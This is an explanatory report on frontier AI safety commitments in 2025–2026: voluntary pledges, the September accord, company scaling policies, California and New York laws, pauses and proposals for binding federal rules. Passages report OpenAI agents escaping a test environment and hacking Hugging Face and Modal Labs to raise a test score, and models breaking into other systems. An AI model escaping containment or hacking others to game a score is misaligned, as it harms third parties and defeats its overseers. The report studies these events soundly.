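Her reading fits the announcements of February 27 very well. Officials who only wanted to secure military systems had no reason to ban Claude from the housing finance agency or to call the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", as Trump did. Retaliation is a less certain explanation for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld. Hegseth had already made "any lawful use" a condition of every AI contract, and he could plausibly also have replaced a company that refused the condition without speaking publicly.

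### What the limits cost, and whether they held

Anthropic told the court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of that loss would have come from other customers deciding that Anthropic was too risky to deal with. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

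The actual loss is harder to establish. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, Defense News reported. Government lawyers replied that its revenue and valuation had kept rising. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the penalties since March. The company's growth therefore doesn't show that it could have survived the penalties without the court's help.

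Anthropic was still defending both limits in October, but it lost the Pentagon as a customer by keeping them. The limits have no effect on the Pentagon once it has switched to other models. Whether the military uses AI for mass surveillance now depends on the law, its own policies and the terms its other suppliers put into their contracts.

No other frontier developer is known to have taken the same stand. Rivals had little commercial reason to, since Anthropic's exclusion left more business for them. But some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket that Clearinghouse reproduces. Technology trade associations, former military leaders, 149 former judges and Dean Ball also supported Anthropic. Thayer filed the only brief marked as supporting the Pentagon.

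That support made it easier for Anthropic to fight, but it didn't give other companies a reason to copy its terms. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without prior findings or process. Her ruling reduces that fear for companies whose main business is outside the military, because it prevents the Pentagon from turning a contract dispute into a general boycott. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves companies that depend on military contracts much more exposed. If it stands, a defense secretary can exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's systems over contract terms he distrusts, and the supplier will have to weigh each restriction against the risk of losing all its work on those systems, including work through other contractors.

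## Company safety commitments and what holds them in place

On February 24, 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework. The company was about to risk its Pentagon business to keep two limits in a contract, but the new framework dropped its best-known safety promise, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. There is no sign that any official had asked for the change.

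AI companies make three kinds of safety commitments: promises to governments, usually made in public and alongside competitors; their own published policies, which they can withdraw whenever they choose; and duties under statutes, which they can't cancel. The same safeguard may appear in all three, so its wording is a poor guide to how hard it would be for a company to drop it.

### The promises of July 2023

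Seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and can't do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

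The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The commitments therefore didn't apply to a company behind the leaders, even when it released its best model. The September text fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

The fullest check on compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored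 zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't describe how gets a zero, and security staff have good reasons to say little. A high score also doesn't show that the commitment had any effect, because the company might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they had changed because of a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. The 2023 commitments didn't require this, so the public still can't tell what difference they made.

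The promises may still formally stand. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) recorded that the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Trump revoked Biden's executive order but left the promises alone, and no such federal regulations have followed. The promises have outlasted the order, partly because they are so easy to keep.

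### The September accord

Trump posted the September 2026 accord under the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is shorter than 400 words, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

1. A company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.
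2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Large banks organize risk control in much the same way. But bank supervisors can inspect a bank themselves and order changes, and the accord has no equivalent. It also doesn't define unacceptable risk. A company could follow all four points, receive a clean audit, and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor assesses only whether the controls work.

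The accord has stronger checks than the 2023 promises because it requires both internal and external reviews, whereas nobody had to audit compliance in 2023. Its disclosure terms are weaker. The companies that made the 2023 promises agreed to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, while the accord's four points send the auditors' findings to the board.

The six signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

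The pledge's text came largely from one of the companies it covers. Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* that Zuckerberg started thinking about it the week before, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping where he talked with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him. He then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft. Two Politico sources cited by Stan said that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Companies that write their own obligations tend to choose ones they can meet, and Rugaber and colleagues noted that the signatories were already taking some of the pledged steps or had promised to.

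Trump conceded that the accord isn't legally binding when he called it "morally binding." Earlier the same day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. Breaking a moral obligation can still have consequences if someone powerful cares about it, and Trump signed the accord alongside the executives. His administration also controls export licenses and federal contracts. But it is unclear whether he would punish a company for skipping an audit, and a later president would have no personal stake in the accord.

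Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, which suggests that it was partly aimed at voters. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

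Reactions to the accord depended mostly on what people thought the alternative was. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation that left some questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

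### The December deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump talked about a committee of around ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The closest thing to it is Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The accord gives the force no power over the companies, but some of its members have power through their other posts. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, runs the FTC, which can sue a company for deceiving the public about its safety practices. Duball noted that Trump had left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Emil Michael, another vice chair, wrote the Pentagon's risk memo against Anthropic and now helps oversee a pledge that Anthropic signed.

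On December 3 the force met the six companies, and the White House published the accord's first dates. Stan lists them:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

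These dates make part of the accord testable, since anyone can ask the six companies on January 1 whether they have an auditor. The last item is weaker than the rest because the White House wrote only that each company "will aim to" have the board committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The bigger weakness is that nobody has announced common standards for the auditors to apply. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop some, but the January deadline is for internal standards. An auditor can truthfully report that a company meets its own standards even if those standards are low. US public companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the accounting rules come from outside the company, and since 2002 a federal oversight board has inspected the audit firms.

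### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the policy required the company to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the company couldn't keep up with the safety procedures, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models," according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

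Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. In March it split its threshold for AI that does AI research into two levels, according to its log of changes. On May 14 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders generally, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3. The company had relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, though the narrower standard may well have been a more honest account of whom it could stop.

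Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, was a much larger change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, called it the most significant update so far. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of these more ambitious measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

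Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either, which makes it hard to persuade others to act.
- **Politics.** The company named "an anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that government action on AI safety had been slow.
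- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organization RAND grades the security of model weights on five levels and considers the highest "currently not possible". Anthropic concluded that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

Anthropic's main argument in the July text is about competition. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up an unconditional promise because of something it expected to happen.

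But the old policy always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was heading for catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote extended this to cases where another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, but would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

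Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed the default for the company's strictest safeguards. They previously applied unless competitors lacked them, but Anthropic now promises to apply them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These conditional promises are in an appendix about competitors. Time reported that the company also promised to delay development if its leaders both considered it the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant.

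People who follow Anthropic disagreed about whether it had broken its word. The employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy to him as conditional on what others did. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments.

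The employee is right about what the text says, and the commenter has a point about how people understood it. Anyone who joined or trusted the company because of its pause promise relied on a commitment that a footnote had already weakened.

In November 2026 Anthropic reached Version 3.4's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so models that normally improved 9-fold in a year by some measure would improve 81-fold.

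On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall rate of progress.

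The 2025 policy would have required security good enough to stop state-backed thieves in the event of dramatic acceleration. The current policy lists roughly that level of security among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own list contains ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, regular alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. These measures still involve a good deal of work, but none of them requires the company to stop training.

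The revised policy made Anthropic more open in some ways. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades in public but doesn't treat as firm commitments. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at defeating its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program. The company completed it in October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which allow outsiders to criticize its assessments. In November, for example, METR said the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

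But Anthropic also keeps changing its rules, and issued five versions between February 24 and July 8. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Each change may be sensible on its own, but together they mean a reader has to check which version applied before deciding whether the company kept its promise.

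### The frameworks of OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google had similar escape clauses before Anthropic rewrote its policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical dangers, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and requires safeguards once a model's capability is "High" or "Critical". OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

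OpenAI reasoned that a competitor's reckless release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It didn't mention the political climate. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger and left it to other policies.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had included a looser escape clause than OpenAI's since February 2025, with no conditions for using it. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer has them. But Google also strengthened the framework in September 2025 by extending it to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control.

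In February 2025 Google removed a separate pledge, not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, from its AI principles. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, said part of the reason was global competition in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". Of the three companies, only Anthropic blames opposition to regulation when explaining its safety framework.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

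In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both did more than their published policies clearly required. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On September 28 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

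The next day Sam Altman said on CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. He wanted to be able to make confident "safety cases". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company that only tests for listed dangers can proceed if it finds none, while one that needs a safety case has to show why it should proceed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release.

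Anthropic followed on November 30. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had already paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable.

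These steps may slow AI progress only slightly. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and smaller-scale research continues during the delay. OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and the company released a successor to the shelved model in November.

Still, a company that dropped its pause promise in February chose nine months later to delay training. The strength of a written promise is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do, though it matters more when the company would rather not act.

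### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden's order used. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased model weights and responds to incidents;
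- follow that framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life.

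The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report dangers.

The second duty makes a company's own policy enforceable. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework mainly risked its reputation. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

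However, SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company. Companies that promise more have more to lose by breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. A company can also keep its ambitious commitments in a separate document. Anthropic does something like this. It meets the laws' requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So although SB 53 was already in force in February, Anthropic could drop the pause promise without violating the act, as long as its compliance framework didn't contain the same promise.

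Vague wording can also let a company avoid a commitment. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. OpenAI had rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High for cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also operate autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A court deciding such a case would have to interpret a framework that the company itself wrote and can revise.

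Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, but private plaintiffs can still cite it in suits brought under other laws. OpenAI faces a class action over its models' hack of Hugging Face. The plaintiffs are suing under California's computer-fraud law, but they cited SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy does not excuse OpenAI, according to Duball.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Legislators had first agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

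The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the penalties. Neither state's law therefore sets a general safety standard that a model must meet before release.

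### The four questions applied

The four-question test of durability gives these answers:

| Commitment | Who can undo it | How fast | Who checks compliance | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 promises | Each company | At once | Nobody officially; researchers can compare what companies publish | Bad publicity |
| September accord | Each company | At once | An auditor each company hires, and its board; the Super Intelligence Force set the first dates | No penalty; possibly the president's displeasure |
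| Company frameworks | Each company's management or board | At once | The company, with outside reviewers in some cases | Reputation, and the trust of staff and customers |
| SB 53 | California's legislature, Congress or the courts | Usually months or years | The attorney general and whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's legislature, Congress or the courts | Usually months or years | The new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

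The two state laws do best, but a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The cost of a lawsuit and the release of internal documents would probably deter a company more than the fine. The laws also require the least in substance. Most of the specific safeguards are in the company frameworks, which are among the easiest commitments to undo.

### A competitor releases a model without safeguards

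Suppose a large American developer that signed the accord releases a model that can help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The company knows this from its tests but doesn't filter dangerous requests.

If the company made the 2023 promises, it had to test for biological risks and report the model's limitations, but it could do both and still release the model. Under the accord it should have controls that monitor biological risks, an auditor, and a board committee that makes sure it fixes any problems. The committee might treat the missing filters as a problem, but the accord doesn't require a delay. Under SB 53 the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment. If its framework promised filters, California can seek a penalty. If the framework disclosed that the company doesn't use any, the release is probably lawful under that act. The federal government's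 quickest response would be another export-control letter, like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic in June, but such a letter would be unrelated to these commitments.

Its competitors then have to decide whether to keep their own filters. Anthropic's current policy is firmer on this than the one it replaced. Anthropic now plans to keep filters at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do, while the 2024 footnote would have allowed it to consider lowering them after a competitor's release. OpenAI could lower its requirements under the April 2025 text if it met the four conditions. Google could also reconsider its protocols, since its adoption of them "may depend" on what others do.

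The marginal-risk argument for lowering safeguards is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company's filters frustrate honest biologists and protect hardly anyone. But the second model may be more capable, and even if it isn't, an attacker could use it to check the first one's answers. The first company might also withdraw its model after a public outcry, but by then other companies would have weakened their safeguards.

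OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor gives little protection in this case, because almost any filter is more protective than none. Its promise to announce the change may give more. If the clause is part of the framework that OpenAI uses to comply with SB 53, lowering the safeguards in secret would break the law.

The competitor could also be a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights. Such a company would have signed none of the promises, its revenue might fall below California's $500 million threshold, and nobody could recall the copies of its model. American companies would have the same grounds for using their exits, even if every American signatory had kept its promises. This case may be more likely than the first, since Chinese developers already publish the weights of models not far behind the frontier.

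### Politics, competition and commercial interest

The dates don't fit well with the idea that opposition to regulation in Washington weakened company policies. Anthropic added its footnote about competitors in October 2024, before Trump won the election. Google published its exit two weeks after Trump took office, which leaves little time for the change of government to have caused it. Hegseth's ultimatum came on the same day as Anthropic's rewrite, but this was almost certainly a coincidence, because the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year.

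Competition explains more, because all three companies' exits depend on what other developers do, and a company that expects to fall behind if it waits has a reason to want such an exit under any president. The companies also have an interest in giving this explanation, since being forced by competitors sounds better than wanting the revenue. Anthropic's statement that the feared situation had not yet arisen makes it harder to know how much pressure there was.

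Politics probably contributed to the change by leaving competitive pressure in place. A law requiring the same safeguards of every American developer would remove much of the reason for the exits. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to act, and it gave up part of its policy when they didn't. But Congress hadn't passed such a law under Biden either, and an American law would not bind Chinese developers or make RAND's highest level of security achievable. A friendlier administration might have delayed the change rather than prevented it.

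The pauses of autumn 2026 are harder to explain by Washington politics, because the White House's views had changed much less than the evidence that models could get out of control. Trump rejected new guardrails on the same day that Altman talked about not training models. OpenAI's September pause followed a specific failure, and by then several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Public worry was high, and lawsuits had begun.

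Commercial self-interest can lead an AI company either to pause or to keep going, so the motive alone is a poor guide to what the company will do. Delaying a model reduces revenue, but an incident can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report that Duball cites.

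Anthropic's release pause could help distinguish between these explanations. The company says the pause will last until its misuse filters improve. If a competitor releases a stronger model before then, the reason Anthropic gave in February for not promising to stop alone will also be a reason to resume early.

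## Proposals for binding federal rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserve the right to reconsider some safeguards if their competitors go without them. A federal law that bound every American developer would weaken that excuse. In 2025 none of the three asked the federal government for a law that could block a model's release. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic wanted a law that could block training as well, and OpenAI wanted shared limits on how capable AI may become.

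### Requests to the new administration in 2025

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all sent the White House ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Most of their requests suited the new administration's politics. OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with a federal testing body in exchange for relief from state laws on frontier models. It argued that Chinese developers would gain if American ones had to follow differing state rules. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and argued that developers should not be held responsible for misuse they can't see or control. Meta defended its practice of releasing models with downloadable weights.

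Anthropic wanted more from the government, including continued federal testing, tighter export controls on chips and better security at the labs, but it did not ask for the government to have the power to block models. In July 2025 it proposed a federal transparency law for the largest developers, and suggested cutoffs of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and equipment. They would have to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Each company would still write its own framework, much as California's SB 53 now allows.

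Sam Altman changed his position the most. In May 2023 he told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. The change of government may have contributed, but OpenAI had also become a much larger business by then, with more to lose from a delayed launch.

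### Anthropic's move to binding rules in June 2026

Anthropic changed its position first. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency. He had supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. In his view, Claude Mythos Preview had made the danger clear for cyberattacks, and the same might soon be true of biological risks.

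Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block its release. He also wanted protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

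That month, after the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, executives at frontier developers told Politico that this improvised approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, saw a "real need for a formal process", PYMNTS reported. But companies were afraid to press the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them too.

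Lekas was asking for protection from the government, whereas Amodei wanted the public protected from AI companies, including his own. Their requests therefore overlap less than they seem to. A formal process could have a deadline, a published test and a right of appeal and still set no higher safety standard than before.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

OpenAI's position changed after an accident that the company disclosed on July 21. Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

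A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems.

On its first day, the letter had 1,134 signatures from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Amodei also signed, so the letter had support from company leadership as well as staff.

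The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter was easy to sign because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed it in a statement that placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, pointed out that the companies were still racing to automate AI research while worrying about what would happen if they succeeded.

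Supporters also had to decide whether to start with domestic rules or an international agreement. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability appear in a particular jurisdiction. The group's earlier plan had put an international agreement ahead of serious domestic regulation, but the group now thought starting with domestic rules might be better. Those rules need only Congress and the president, but they would not cover China, which is the objection Trump and his allies raise most often.

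### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking developers to slow their progress now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it can be checked by September 2027.

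Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He now considered the models good subjects for safety research, and thought that even one or two more years before they reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
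2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone. Bank supervisors already work inside some banks in a similar way. The second step depends heavily on the first, because without people inside the companies, nobody could tell whether a rival had kept to an agreed pace.

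Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### The November plan

Amodei's second essay, of November 30, turned the idea into an outline for a federal law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh set out its five parts:

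1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organizations test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The inside access that Anthropic offered voluntarily in September becomes compulsory for all frontier developers.
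4. **A speed limit.** After training a significantly more capable model, a developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.
5. **Pacing.** A developer can't train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Each proposal had the law intervene earlier. In 2025 Anthropic wanted developers to publish information. In June 2026 it wanted a check before release. By November it wanted checks before and during training, because a model may escape or speed up the building of a more dangerous one even if nobody outside the company can use it. The Hugging Face hack fits this reasoning, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and a law that covered only public releases might not have applied.

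The June export controls also seem to have influenced Amodei's proposal. He wanted any blocking decision to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, the opposite of what OpenAI and Google had asked for in 2025.

The speed limit is the newest part, and how much it would slow research depends on how often it applies. A developer that trained two significantly better models a year would spend four to six months of each year unable to use its newest model for this kind of research. By Amodei's own account, American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. But researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose much less than four to six months of progress. Congress would also have to define "significantly greater capabilities",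 and a developer could try to stay just below that threshold.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter as long as the wait it proposes for the law. Parekh reports that Amodei calls this and his other voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The other steps include moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved. Amodei argues that a law is needed because voluntary steps can't be enough, since a single company that refuses to join in could endanger the public.

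In a memo published the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. They wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week there was "no path forward without regulation".

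| Date | Company | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
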